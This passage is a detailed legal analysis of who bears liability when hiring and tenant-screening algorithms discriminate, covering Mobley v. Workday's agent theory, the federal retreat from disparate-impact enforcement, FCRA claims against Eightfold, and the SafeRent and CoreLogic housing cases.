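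Disability claims do not require group statistics. The ADA bans selection criteria that screen out, or tend to screen out, an individual because of a disability unless the employer can justify them. A deaf applicant who scores badly on a voice interview could sue without knowing how other deaf applicants fared.

### Why buying the tool is no defence

The employer remains liable even if the vendor is liable too. The statutes prohibit an employer from using an unjustified practice with a disparate impact, whoever designed it. In *Griggs*, for example, Duke Power used two commercial aptitude tests, the Wonderlic and the Bennett. The ADA also expressly forbids employers to take part in contracts that have the effect of subjecting applicants to disability discrimination.

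If an employer could escape liability by pleading ignorance, it would have a reason not to ask the vendor how the hiring tool works. Liability may still seem hard on an employer that cannot inspect the vendor's model. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC who defends its earlier approach, warns in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that such systems can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot adequately explain.

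Step 2 is the difficult one in practice, because the insurer must prove that the scores are job-related. The vendor probably has the evidence, so a careful employer would ask for it before signing the contract. The court in *Mobley* has not tested any of this, because the plaintiff sued only Workday.

### What a successful claimant receives

The remedies for disparate impact under Title VII are modest. Section 706 lets a court order the defendant to stop the practice, hire the claimant, and pay her back pay and lawyers' fees. Back pay can start no earlier than two years before she filed her complaint with the EEOC, and the court deducts what she earned, or could have earned with reasonable effort. If the job paid $80,000 a year and she earned $50,000 a year elsewhere during a two-year case, she would receive $60,000 in back pay.

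The court cannot order the employer to hire her or give her back pay if the employer turned her down for a reason other than discrimination. The insurer had one vacancy and several hundred candidates, so it could argue that most of them would not have got the job under any system.

A separate statute allows punitive damages and damages for distress only when the discrimination was intentional. It caps the combined amount at $300,000 per claimant against the largest employers. The ADEA allows claimants to recover lost wages, doubled for wilful violations, but not damages for distress.

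An order against the vendor could help other applicants more than the money helps her. The vendor cannot give her a job at the insurer, but a court could order the vendor to change the scoring in a product that many employers use.

### The federal retreat

On 27 January 2025 the EEOC withdrew its 2023 guidance on how Title VII's disparate-impact rules apply to hiring algorithms. The guidance had warned employers that they could be liable for a vendor's tool. In April, Executive Order 14281 announced a policy "to eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts" (quoted in Chang) and directed agencies to give such cases low priority.

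Applicants thereby lost the help of an agency that can investigate and sue employers. The loss may be limited in AI cases. According to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the EEOC had not sued over an employer's use of AI even before the order, though this leaves out a 2022 case about software with a fixed age limit. The EEOC had, however, filed a brief supporting vendor liability in *Mobley*.

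The Justice Department went further in June 2026, when the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concluded that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers to make race-based decisions to avoid lawsuits. It advised that selection procedures such as aptitude tests are presumptively job-related, and that an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, a standard most résumé-scoring tools would easily meet.

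Former agency leaders dispute this. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, they argue that the Supreme Court has long treated the rules on intentional discrimination and disparate impact as compatible. They also object that the opinion relies on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. The opinion has more recent support in *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 voting-rights decision that required a strong inference of intentional discrimination. But a presumption that tests are job-related is hard to reconcile with section 703(k), which requires the employer to prove that they are. Courts don't have to follow the opinion, and a footnote excludes the ADEA from its scope.

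The four-fifths guideline is still in effect. According to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the EEOC planned to finalize its rescission of the Guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, though such dates often slip. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the rescission went to the White House for review. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has already removed references to the Guidelines from its own hiring rules. Courts could keep using the four-fifths ratio after a rescission, since it has always been just a rule of thumb. The rescission might matter more to employers, who would lose an officially approved method of showing that a test is valid.

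Private lawsuits can continue because neither an agency nor a president can repeal a statute. Chang adds that the case for vendor liability rests on the words "any agent" and their common-law meaning, not on the EEOC's guidance. A Title VII claimant must still file a charge with the EEOC first, but the agency cannot block her lawsuit by doing nothing. If it dismisses the charge, or 180 days pass without a lawsuit or settlement, it must notify her, and she then has 90 days to sue. The deadline for filing the charge is a bigger danger, because she generally has 180 days from the rejection, or 300 in states with their own enforcement agency, and may not learn in that time that software rejected her.

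## What has Mobley v. Workday decided about vendors?

A federal trial judge in California has ruled that a company selling hiring software can be liable as the legal agent of the employers that use it, if the plaintiffs' allegations are true. The rulings since Derek Mobley sued Workday in February 2023 concern which claims may go ahead, who may join them and what evidence the plaintiffs may see. No judge or jury has yet found that Workday's software discriminates, that the software rejected anyone by itself, or that Workday is any employer's legal agent.

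### Two complaints

Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. According to Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024), he alleged that employers using Workday's screening tool had rejected all of his 80 to 100 applications.

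Judge Rita Lin dismissed this complaint on 19 January 2024. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's history of the case, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she found that the complaint alleged too little to treat Workday as an employment agency, an agent or an indirect employer. (An indirect employer is a company that interferes with someone's relationship with their actual employer.) She also found that Mobley's own rejections did not show a wider pattern. The law firm Proskauer (2024) quotes her as finding it unclear "what or whose specific use of the tools" was discriminatory. She gave Mobley a month to amend the complaint.

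The second complaint was more specific. Mobley now said he had submitted more than 100 applications since 2017. Hewlett Packard rejected him for a job with the same requirements as the one he was already doing there as a contractor. He applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 one morning and received a rejection at 1:50. Many employers also made him take Workday-branded personality tests, on which he says people with depression tend to do worse.

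### The delegation test

When a defendant moves to dismiss a case, the judge assumes that the allegations are true and considers only whether they state a plausible claim. Judge Lin applied that standard in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), issued on 12 July. She again rejected the employment-agency theory, because Mobley had found the vacancies himself, but accepted that Workday could be an agent.

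Under the court's test, an outside company may be liable as an employer's agent if the employer has delegated to it a function that employers traditionally perform, such as deciding whom to reject or interview. The software must also do more than apply the client's criteria "in a rote way". Mobley alleged that Workday's tools took part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

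Judge Lin illustrated the limit with an employer that uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and discards everyone over forty. The employer has discriminated, but neither the company that made the spreadsheet program nor the email provider that delivers the rejections is its agent.

The judge saw no reason to treat software differently from a person doing the same work. She wrote that the pension company in *Spirt* could not have escaped liability by selling the university a program that paid women less. She also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The lawyer agreed that an employer who knew nothing about it would not be liable for intentional discrimination. Without agent liability, then, nobody would be liable for it. Applicants could still bring a disparate-impact claim against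 the employer, but they would lose the damages that are available only for intentional discrimination.

Workday first raised its broadest argument at the hearing. It said the statutes make employers liable for their agents but do not make the agents themselves liable, and it relied on *Miller*, the Ninth Circuit decision protecting individual supervisors from liability. Judge Lin held that Workday had raised the argument too late and also rejected it on the merits.

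The evidence that Workday's software made decisions was thin but sufficient at this stage. Judge Lin inferred automation from the number of rejections and from emails like the one at 1:50 a.m. In their paper *Mobley v. Workday*, See and Tyman (2024) point out that a fast rejection might only mean that the employer had set a minimum qualification and the software applied it. Workday gave the same explanation in a 2025 brief. A customer can, for example, tell the software to reject anyone who is unwilling to relocate, and Workday says its AI plays no part in this. If that is what happened at Unum, Mobley's most striking evidence shows only that Workday's software, like the spreadsheet, carried out the employer's instructions.

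Mobley lost his other claims. His claim of intentional discrimination failed because he had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday intended to discriminate, and knowing about unequal results does not amount to intending them. His California-law claim that Workday had aided discrimination by its customers failed because he had not identified any customer that discriminated or shown that Workday knew about it. Judge Lin did not decide whether Workday might also be an indirect employer.

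### From rejections to scores

In February 2025 Mobley asked to turn his age claim into a collective action, a group lawsuit that people must choose to join. Courts in the Ninth Circuit usually handle such requests in two stages. In the first, the plaintiff needs little more than plausible allegations that the group's members are in a similar position, and if he succeeds, the court only notifies people who might want to join. In the second, after the parties have exchanged evidence, the defendant can ask the judge to break up the group, and the judge examines the evidence closely.

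Judge Lin allowed the first stage, preliminary certification, on 16 May 2025 in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). Workday had argued that the group had no members because its software doesn't recommend anyone. Judge Lin cited Workday's description of Candidate Skills Match, a feature that compares the skills in a résumé with those in the job posting and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". She wrote that somebody whose match was "low" could count as having been denied a recommendation. She also reasoned that taking part in a decision is "broader than auto-rejections", so software can take part even if it never rejects anyone by itself.

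The collective covers people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and meet three conditions:

- Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application.
- The result was not a recommendation to hire.
- The employer received that result, or Workday's software rejected the applicant automatically.

Judge Lin left the parties to work out which scores count as a recommendation. She excluded anyone whom the software had screened only on criteria the employer chose, as a spreadsheet would.

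This changed what the plaintiffs have to prove. In 2024 the case depended heavily on emails that looked automated. Now an applicant can join if an employer received a poor score for her, which should be easier to show. But a poor score is weaker evidence that the employer delegated its decision, because the employer might have ignored the score.

Judge Lin thought the court could address differences of this kind later. She reasoned that whether the AI puts older applicants at a disadvantage is a single question, however much weight each employer gives the scores. Members also did not have to be qualified for the jobs. An applicant who has to compete on unequal terms can ask a court to order changes to the software even if she would not have been hired, although she would need to show more to get damages. Workday had questioned the first five plaintiffs under oath, and several admitted applying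 for jobs they were not qualified for. One had got a job at Target through Workday's platform.

Just over 15,000 people have joined the group. Workday told the court that employers had used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications during the period, and commentators have often repeated that number. It exaggerates the size of the group because one person can submit many applications (one plaintiff says she made about 2,000), and because it includes applications from younger people and applications to employers that never switched the AI on.

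Chang reports that on 29 July 2025 Judge Lin extended the collective to people scored by HiredScore, a company that Workday had bought the year before. She rejected Workday's argument that HiredScore was a separate product on a separate platform, and left its argument that HiredScore's algorithms work differently for the second stage. To keep a customer's applicants out of the collective, Workday has to prove that its AI never scored or ranked anyone for that customer, or that the customer didn't use the AI in screening. A vendor that buys another company's scoring tool during a lawsuit may therefore face additional plaintiffs in that lawsuit.

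### New claims and missing evidence

In November 2025 the plaintiffs asked to add three more named plaintiffs, sex discrimination claims, and claims under California's employment statute, FEHA. Judge Lin criticized the delay in January 2026, saying the evidence indicated that the plaintiffs' lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel", according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a running list of reports on the case. The remark could still matter, because a judge must be satisfied with the lawyers before letting them represent a class.

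She allowed the new complaint but dismissed parts of it early in 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the FEHA claims had no stated connection to California and that one plaintiff's disability claim needed more detail. The plaintiffs could correct both problems.

Workday failed to get the federal age claim thrown out. It argued that job applicants cannot bring disparate-impact claims under the ADEA, and that the decision Judge Lin had followed on this point was no longer good law. Workday said that decision had deferred to the EEOC's reading of the statute, and in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. According to Chang, Judge Lin replied that the earlier decision did not depend on deference.

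The plaintiffs were less successful in obtaining evidence. On 29 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to order Workday to hand over the results of its own bias tests, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*. Workday's lawyers had chosen the data for the tests and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege protected the results. Beeler also held that Workday had not waived the privilege by publicising that it tests for bias. A few weeks later the company told HR Dive that it tests its products "rigorously" to confirm that they do not harm protected groups.

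The plaintiffs could do their own analysis if they had the applications, but Judge Beeler refused to order Workday to produce those either. Workday's contracts allow it to disclose a customer's data under a court order, but she held that this did not give it a legal right to obtain the data on demand. The plaintiffs have to request the applications from the employers, and some employers have referred them back to Workday. The plaintiffs did win access to reports on the make-up of Workday's workforce, because Workday uses the same tools to hire its staff.

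On 22 June 2026 Judge Lin let the FEHA claims proceed. The plaintiffs now alleged that Workday designs, trains and runs its tools at its California headquarters, and she held that this was enough even for applicants who live outside California. She also relied on *Raines*, the California decision on medical screening, to hold that Workday would be liable for its own conduct, so the plaintiffs do not first have to prove that a customer broke the law. Many large software companies have their headquarters in California, and they could face FEHA claims from applicants across the country if other judges agree with her.

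In the same ruling, Judge Lin let the disability claim of Jill Hughes, who has asthma and has survived cancer, proceed. Hughes alleges that the software can infer illness from "proxy indicators", such as gaps in employment history, according to Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*. The judge removed a claim of bias against Asian American applicants and a theory that Workday was liable as an employer because it uses the tools on its own applicants, both of which the plaintiffs had added without permission.

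In March, Workday asked to appeal the ADEA question immediately to the Ninth Circuit. Judge Lin refused because an immediate appeal would not advance the case, Law360 reported on 6 July. The Ninth Circuit can still consider the question after a final judgment. If it sided with Workday, all 15,000 people in the collective would lose the federal claim they joined to bring. No appeals court has reviewed the agent theory in this case either.

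### Workday's November filings

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Judge Lin to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. They allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, which leads it to favor applicants who resemble current employees. Workday denies this, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

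On 10 November, Workday opposed the classes and asked the judge to break up the age collective. It called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday says that two different companies built the three features at issue and trained them on different data. It says that each customer decides whether to switch the features on and how to configure them, and that recruiters and hiring managers then decide whom to reject. Workday concludes that a court could only judge job by job whether it acted as an agent.

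Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored most of the 15,000 people who joined. This may be the argument that most threatens the collective, since only people whom the AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened belong in it. But applicants can hardly be expected to know which features an employer had switched on. Workday acknowledged in court in 2025 that it can see this for its customers, and it said it could look up an applicant's Candidate Skills Match score with a customer's consent. So the evidence is missing partly because applicants don't hold the records.

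Another argument is that the AI made no visible difference. In their declarations, the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and at nearly 500 that had not. This weakens the inference that the software must have caused a long run of rejections. The plaintiffs' own figures for 2024, which BIN 1230 reports, also weaken it. Employers made about 27 million offers on 356 million applications through Workday, or roughly one offer for every thirteen. If every application had that chance, about one in 2,700 people who applied a hundred times would get no offers by chance alone.

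But the comparison can't show that the AI is harmless. Suppose it cut an older applicant's chance of an offer from 8 percent to 5 percent. In a hundred applications, she would expect 92 failures without the AI and 95 with it, and her declaration would read much the same either way. Detecting a difference that small requires data on many applicants, including their ages.

The plaintiffs don't seem to have data on applicants' ages. Workday says their expert did not analyse age, because the records they obtained do not include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation. A disparate-impact claim requires proof of both a disparity and its cause, so these gaps are a serious problem for the age claim unless the plaintiffs can find a substitute for age, such as graduation dates. Judge Lin suggested using graduation dates in 2025 to find people to notify, but several of the first plaintiffs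 had left dates off their applications to hide their age.

She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027 and had not ruled on either by late November 2026, when *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reported on them. If she breaks up the collective, its members can still sue individually, but few are likely to pay for a machine learning expert to recover lost wages from one job. The agent theory would survive, because it comes from the 2024 ruling and does not depend on the size of the group.

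### Chang's defence of the agent theory

Chang, who gives the fullest defence of the agent theory, argues that *Loper Bright* helps the plaintiffs. Many lawyers assume that the decision undermines the theory, since the EEOC supported it and has since withdrawn its guidance on AI, though Workday itself has used *Loper Bright* only against the age claim. Chang's argument starts from the fact that Title VII does not define "agent". In *Nationwide Mutual Insurance v. Darden* (1992), the Supreme Court held that when Congress uses a common-law term without defining it, courts should presume that it meant the common-law meaning. Judges have more reason to apply that presumption now that they can no longer defer to an agency. The Court also used common-law agency in 1998 to decide when employers are liable for harassment by supervisors.

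This is convincing up to a point, but it raises a problem for Judge Lin's ruling. At common law, a legal agent is subject to the principal's control. Her test came from earlier discrimination cases and depends on the function the employer delegated, so she never worked through the common-law elements. She even distinguished *Miller* partly on the ground that Workday's tools were not under the "tight control" of its customers. An appeals court that took *Darden* seriously would ask what control those customers do have.

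Chang answers that an employer gives up the moment-to-moment screening but keeps the right to control it. The employer can end the contract, switch features off or reconfigure them, audit the results, and override any of them. A right of control counts even if it is never used. Under the Restatement, a person can also be a legal agent even if the principal cannot control the agent's professional judgment. For example, a lawyer is a client's legal agent even though the client cannot tell the lawyer how to reason about the law.

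Some of these powers are weak evidence that an employer controls the vendor. Any customer can cancel a contract or ignore a product, and an employer that overrides a score is controlling only its own decision. Configuration is better evidence, because telling the software what to look for resembles what Cervantes did when it told its labour contractor how many workers it wanted and when. The Tenth Circuit thought a jury could find agency on those facts. It is still debatable whether changing a setting amounts to instructing the company that wrote the software.

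Chang also treats it as uncontested that Workday acts on employers' behalf, but Workday contests this. In its 2025 brief, Workday compared its recruiting software to Microsoft Word, which customers buy and use as they choose, and denied performing a service for them. The comparison is hard to accept for a product that grades applicants, but a court will have to address it.

Workday makes the common-law control requirement for agency easier to satisfy when it insists that customers control its tools. Its better argument is that customers delegated nothing because they made every decision themselves.

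### A recommendation that recruiters rarely override

Whether that argument works depends on how recruiters use the scores. Suppose the insurer's software no longer rejects anyone. It grades 400 applicants, and the recruiter can open any file. The recruiter interviews 38 of the 40 people graded "strong" and 2 of the other 360. The 57-year-old applicant has a "low" grade and doesn't get an interview.

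Chang considers the vendor the insurer's agent. On this view, whether a vendor is an agent depends on how much weight its product carries in the decision. A database of candidates without scores carries none, while software that rejects applicants automatically carries a great deal. A recommendation that recruiters may reject but almost never do carries as much weight as an automatic rejection. Chang cites *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), in which the Supreme Court held that an employer can be liable when a biased supervisor influences someone else's decision to dismiss an employee. *Staub* helps to show that the grade caused the rejection, but not that the vendor was an agent, since nobody doubted that the supervisor worked for the hospital.

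Workday would reply that the insurer switched the grades on and that the recruiter could have interviewed anyone. Only 2 of the 360 people were interviewed, so the recruiter's freedom looks mostly theoretical. But the recruiter may have followed the grades simply because they were right. If nearly all of the 360 had no claims experience, someone reading every file would have reached much the same result.

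The software's logs would be better evidence, since they might show whether the recruiter opened the low-graded files. Evidence that similar applicants got interviews before the insurer switched the grades on would also help. An expert could also compare applicants just above and just below the line between two grades. If their qualifications are almost the same but their chances of an interview are very different, the grade probably determines who gets one.

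An applicant will have none of this when she files her complaint. Chang suggests she could rely on the vendor's advertising, such as a claim that the product cuts screening time by a given percentage, or on statistics showing that nobody below a certain score gets an interview. The advertising is weak evidence, since software can save a recruiter time just by putting the files in a sensible order. The statistics would be much stronger, but she could rarely get them without discovery.

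Chang's test could also hurt the people already suing. If a vendor is an agent only when recruiters defer to its scores, whether Workday is an agent will vary by employer, and perhaps by vacancy. Workday makes a very similar argument for breaking up the collective. Judge Lin could avoid the problem by holding that an employer delegates part of its hiring whenever it uses a vendor's AI to score applicants, whatever its recruiters do with the scores. The 15,000 could then stay in one collective, but Workday would also be the agent of an employer whose recruiters never looked at a score.

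## How have other screening-algorithm cases assigned responsibility?

In January 2026 two job applicants in California, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI, which vets potential hires for companies such as Microsoft and PayPal (Fortune, 2026). They argue that Eightfold is legally much the same as a company that runs background checks, and that it has ignored the rules for such companies. They don't allege discrimination, and their case doesn't depend on how closely recruiters follow Eightfold's scores.

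### Eightfold and the credit-reporting route

Eightfold's software predicts whether an applicant suits a job and attaches labels such as "team player" or "introvert" before anyone reads the application, according to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). The plaintiffs say these assessments are consumer reports under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), and they also rely on a similar California statute.

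Despite its name, the FCRA covers more than credit. A consumer report can be any communication about a person's character, reputation or personal characteristics, if a consumer reporting agency supplies it for use as a factor in decisions about credit, insurance or employment. A consumer reporting agency is a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people, for a fee, in order to supply such reports to others. A vendor that meets this definition has several duties:

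- Before supplying a report, it must get the employer to certify that it has told the applicant about the report and has her written permission. The employer must also certify that it won't use the report to break equal-opportunity law.
- It must follow reasonable procedures to make its reports as accurate as possible.
- It must show the applicant her file if she asks, and investigate anything in it that she disputes, usually within 30 days.

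The employer also has a duty to give an applicant a copy of the report and a summary of her rights before rejecting her because of it. If the grades in the insurer example are consumer reports, the insurer breaks this rule every time its software sends an automatic rejection.

The applicant doesn't have to show that the vendor was anyone's legal agent, because the FCRA imposes these duties on the vendor directly. She also needs no statistics about age or race, since the violation is the missing notice or permission. How much the report influenced the decision hardly matters either, because it need only be one factor. Chang links the plaintiffs' choice of statute to this last point, reasoning that Eightfold only recommends candidates, so an agency claim against it would be weaker than one against Workday.

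National Law Review puts statutory damages at $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, so a class of 50,000 applicants could claim between $5 million and $50 million without proving that anybody lost a job. But proving that the violations were wilful would be hard. In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a company does not violate the FCRA recklessly, and so wilfully, if it followed a reasonable reading of an unclear provision. Eightfold can argue that no court had ruled that its scores were consumer reports. If the violation was merely careless, applicants can recover only losses they can prove.

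The right to see the file would help an applicant who doesn't know why she was rejected, but the FCRA does not require an agency to disclose "risk scores or predictors" in response to such a request, so a vendor might give her the data and withhold her score. She would have a better chance of getting the score from the employer, which has to give her a copy of the report. A vendor could also perform all of these duties and still sell discriminatory scores.

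### Is a match score a consumer report?

Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case in April 2026, arguing that it makes software which employers build into their own systems for internal use (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). In July it added that it neither compiles dossiers from outside sources nor sells reports, and called the FCRA a lasting solution "just to a different problem" (MLex, *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case*, 2026). The court had not yet ruled on the motion at that point. The plaintiffs filed the case in state court, but it is now in the same federal district as *Mobley*.

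An earlier decision from that district helps Eightfold. LinkedIn used to offer employers a "Reference Search" that found people who might have worked with an applicant. In 2015 a magistrate judge held that the results were not consumer reports (Mintz, 2015). The FCRA exempts information solely about dealings between the consumer and whoever makes the report, and the judge applied that exemption because the plaintiffs had given LinkedIn their work histories to publish.

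The comparison works only if Eightfold's information also came from the applicants. The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold scrapes inaccurate or incomplete data from third parties, according to National Law Review. Eightfold denies the allegations and says that candidates or customers provide its data. But Built In reports that the company says its data include material from career sites, job boards and LinkedIn. Both accounts could be true if Eightfold uses the outside material to train its models and scores each applicant only on what she submitted. Training a model on other people's careers is different from compiling a file on her. If the software also looks up her LinkedIn profile and adds it to her application, it is doing something much closer to a background check.

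The plaintiffs' best argument rests on the word "evaluates" in the statute, since a match score is plainly an evaluation. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, took a similar view of hiring scores in 2024, but withdrew that guidance in May 2025 along with dozens of other documents. Polenberg (2026) objects in *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* that the vendors are tool builders and that legislators, not courts, should decide what they owe applicants. Congress defined a reporting agency by what it does and not by its technology, so the statute's age is a weak objection. The tool-builder objection is stronger, because a company that licenses software for an employer to run on the employer's own records may not be supplying a report to anybody.

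### Claims against the employer

An applicant who sues the employer doesn't have to establish how the law classifies the vendor. In August 2025 Arshon Harper sued Sirius XM, the radio company, in a federal court in Michigan. He had applied for about 150 jobs there, and Workforce Bulletin reports that Sirius XM rejected him for all but one. Harper, who is African American, blames a screening tool made by iCIMS. He says it built past bias into its assessments, and that details such as postcodes and colleges served as proxies for race. He claims both disparate impact and intentional discrimination under Title VII.

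Harper sued without a lawyer (Fisher Phillips, 2025), but he now has lawyers. In January 2026, Sirius XM asked the judge to rule in its favour on the written pleadings alone. Both sides had finished their arguments by 12 March, according to the court docket on PacerMonitor, and Metz Lewis' *The Monday Coffee Brief* (2026) still described the case as pending on 17 August.

Harper did not sue iCIMS, which makes it harder for him to prove how the tool works. His lawyers attached three iCIMS product guides to their response, including one on complying with New York City's law on automated hiring tools. Such guides may show what the product can do, but not which features Sirius XM switched on or how they scored him. Harper can demand documents from iCIMS if his case survives. Mobley's plaintiffs have the opposite difficulty because they sued the vendor, while the employers hold the applications.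 A win for Harper would confirm that an employer is responsible for a tool it bought, but would leave open whether the tool's maker is also liable.

The EEOC's case against iTutorGroup was much simpler. iTutorGroup hired tutors in the United States to teach English online to students in China. The EEOC alleged that in 2020 its application software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, more than 200 qualified people in all. One woman was rejected when she gave her real date of birth, then got an interview when she applied again with a later date of birth.

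iTutorGroup settled in 2023 for $365,000, or less than $1,825 for each rejected applicant, and denied wrongdoing. Commentators often call this the first AI hiring settlement, but a fixed age limit needs no AI. It closely resembles the spreadsheet in Judge Lin's example. The case involved no separate vendor and no dispute about how a model reached its results. Because the parties settled, it created no precedent even on the easy question of whether an employer may program such a rule.

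A complaint filed in March 2025 names both the employer, Intuit, and the vendor, HireVue. The American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado filed it with the EEOC and the state's civil rights agency on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman who already worked for Intuit. She applied for a promotion and had to record a video interview on HireVue's platform. She says that Intuit refused her request for human captioning and turned her down for the promotion, and that the feedback advised her to practise active listening. The complaint relies on the ADA, Title VII and Colorado's anti-discrimination statute.

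Intuit and HireVue both deny the allegations, and HireVue says that Intuit did not use its AI scoring in this interview. If that is right, the theory that speech software marked her down fails. The captioning claim would remain, because an employer that refuses a reasonable accommodation can be liable even if a person judges the interview. Filing the complaint did not establish that either company was liable, and outsiders can't easily follow the case because agencies keep such complaints confidential while they investigate.

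### Two products from one tenant-screening company

Landlords also buy scores, and housing applicants have taken their claims against vendors further than job applicants have. The two leading cases both concern SafeRent Solutions, which used to be called CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, according to Cohen Milstein (2024), a law firm that represented the plaintiffs in both cases.

*Louis v. SafeRent*, filed in 2022, concerned the SafeRent Score, a number meant to predict how reliable a tenant would be. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts who had a housing voucher, a public rent subsidy, lost an apartment because of her score. Cohen Milstein says public authorities pay on average more than 73 percent of a voucher holder's rent directly to the landlord, yet the score did not account for this. Landlords could not adjust the score or give a voucher any weight in it. Louis and another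 tenant claimed disparate impact on Black and Hispanic applicants under the federal Fair Housing Act, and discrimination against voucher holders under Massachusetts law.

SafeRent argued that landlords made the final decision. The judge refused to dismiss the discrimination claims on that ground, according to ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement*. SafeRent then settled for $2.275 million, and the court gave final approval on 20 November 2024. For five years, SafeRent may not include a score, or an accept-or-decline recommendation based on one, in its reports on voucher holders, and landlords who request a score must certify that the applicant has no voucher, as Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent's $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024) reports. The settlement binds only the parties, and nobody proved at trial that the score discriminated.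 The judge's earlier ruling gives some support for suing a vendor, but other courts need not follow it.

The other case, *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic*, went to trial and then to appeal. In 2016 Carmen Arroyo wanted to move into a larger apartment in her building with her son Mikhail, who had suffered a brain injury in an accident. The property manager, WinnResidential, screened Mikhail with CrimSAFE, a tool that searches criminal records, and rejected him. The leasing staff could see only that CrimSAFE had found a record. Eight months later, Arroyo found out that the record was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania, and the following spring she learned that the charge had been withdrawn. WinnResidential let Mikhail move in more than a year after rejecting him.

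WinnResidential told the state's human rights commission that it did not know the facts behind such findings because it trusted CoreLogic's reports. CoreLogic maintained that WinnResidential had made the decision. Arroyo settled with WinnResidential and sued CoreLogic, claiming that the use of criminal records disproportionately excluded Hispanic applicants. She lost after a ten-day trial.

In February 2026 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld that result in *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026), but it rejected part of the trial judge's reasoning in a way that helps people who sue vendors. The Fair Housing Act forbids anyone to "otherwise make unavailable or deny" housing because of race, and the court held that this wording does not exclude any class of defendant. A screening company can therefore be liable without being a landlord or a landlord's legal agent.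 Title VII has no equally broad wording for software vendors, which is why Mobley needs the agent theory.

Arroyo lost on causation. She had to show a direct relation between CoreLogic's conduct and the rejection, and the court found that too many of WinnResidential's own choices came between the two. WinnResidential chose which offences counted and how far back CrimSAFE should look. It also hid the full report from its leasing staff because it feared that their commissions would influence their decisions. The report included instructions for the landlord to check that the records applied to the applicant and to follow its own policies, but the leasing agent simply told Arroyo that the answer was no.

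Arroyo argued that CoreLogic could have stopped landlords from screening on old records or on charges that didn't lead to a conviction. The court answered that federal law allows companies to report convictions, as well as other records less than seven years old, and that a vendor is not liable merely for making lawful information available. The judges also dismissed the housing centre's own claim, because an organisation can't gain the right to sue by spending money to oppose a product. That will make it harder for advocacy groups to bring test cases for applicants who don't know that an algorithm rejected them.

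At trial, Arroyo had won $1,000 and punitive damages under the FCRA because CoreLogic would not show her Mikhail's file, but she lost these too on appeal. CoreLogic had at first asked for a power of attorney that Mikhail was legally unable to give. It later told her that a court certificate with a visible seal would do, but she never sent one. Still, the court accepted that late disclosure can be a real injury, since with the file she could have had the charge dismissed sooner. That may help applicants who sue under the FCRA over hiring scores.

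### Who chose the criteria?

Landlords chose what CrimSAFE searched for, but they could not change the formula behind the SafeRent Score, which the vendor designed. This difference probably explains the two results better than the landlord's control over the final decision, which was the same for both products.

But the Second Circuit's opinion can support a broader defence. The court said that liability stops at the "first step" after the defendant's conduct, and that the landlord's discretionary decisions came between CrimSAFE and the rejection. Read literally, this would protect the vendor of almost any score that a person could have ignored. Workday could make the same argument, since Title VII also requires proof of causation.

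The narrower reading is more convincing. The court cited with approval cases in which insurers and estate agents faced liability even though someone else sold or rented the home. It also considered *Staub*, the Supreme Court's biased-supervisor case, which Chang uses against vendors. The court distinguished it partly because the screening policies "did not originate with CoreLogic", which would not be true of a vendor that writes the formula. The first-step rule also comes from a case with a much more remote injury, in which Miami sued banks for property-tax revenue it had lost after discriminatory lending led to foreclosures. A vendor's low score that leads a landlord to reject an applicant harms that applicant much more directly than the banks' loans harmed Miami.

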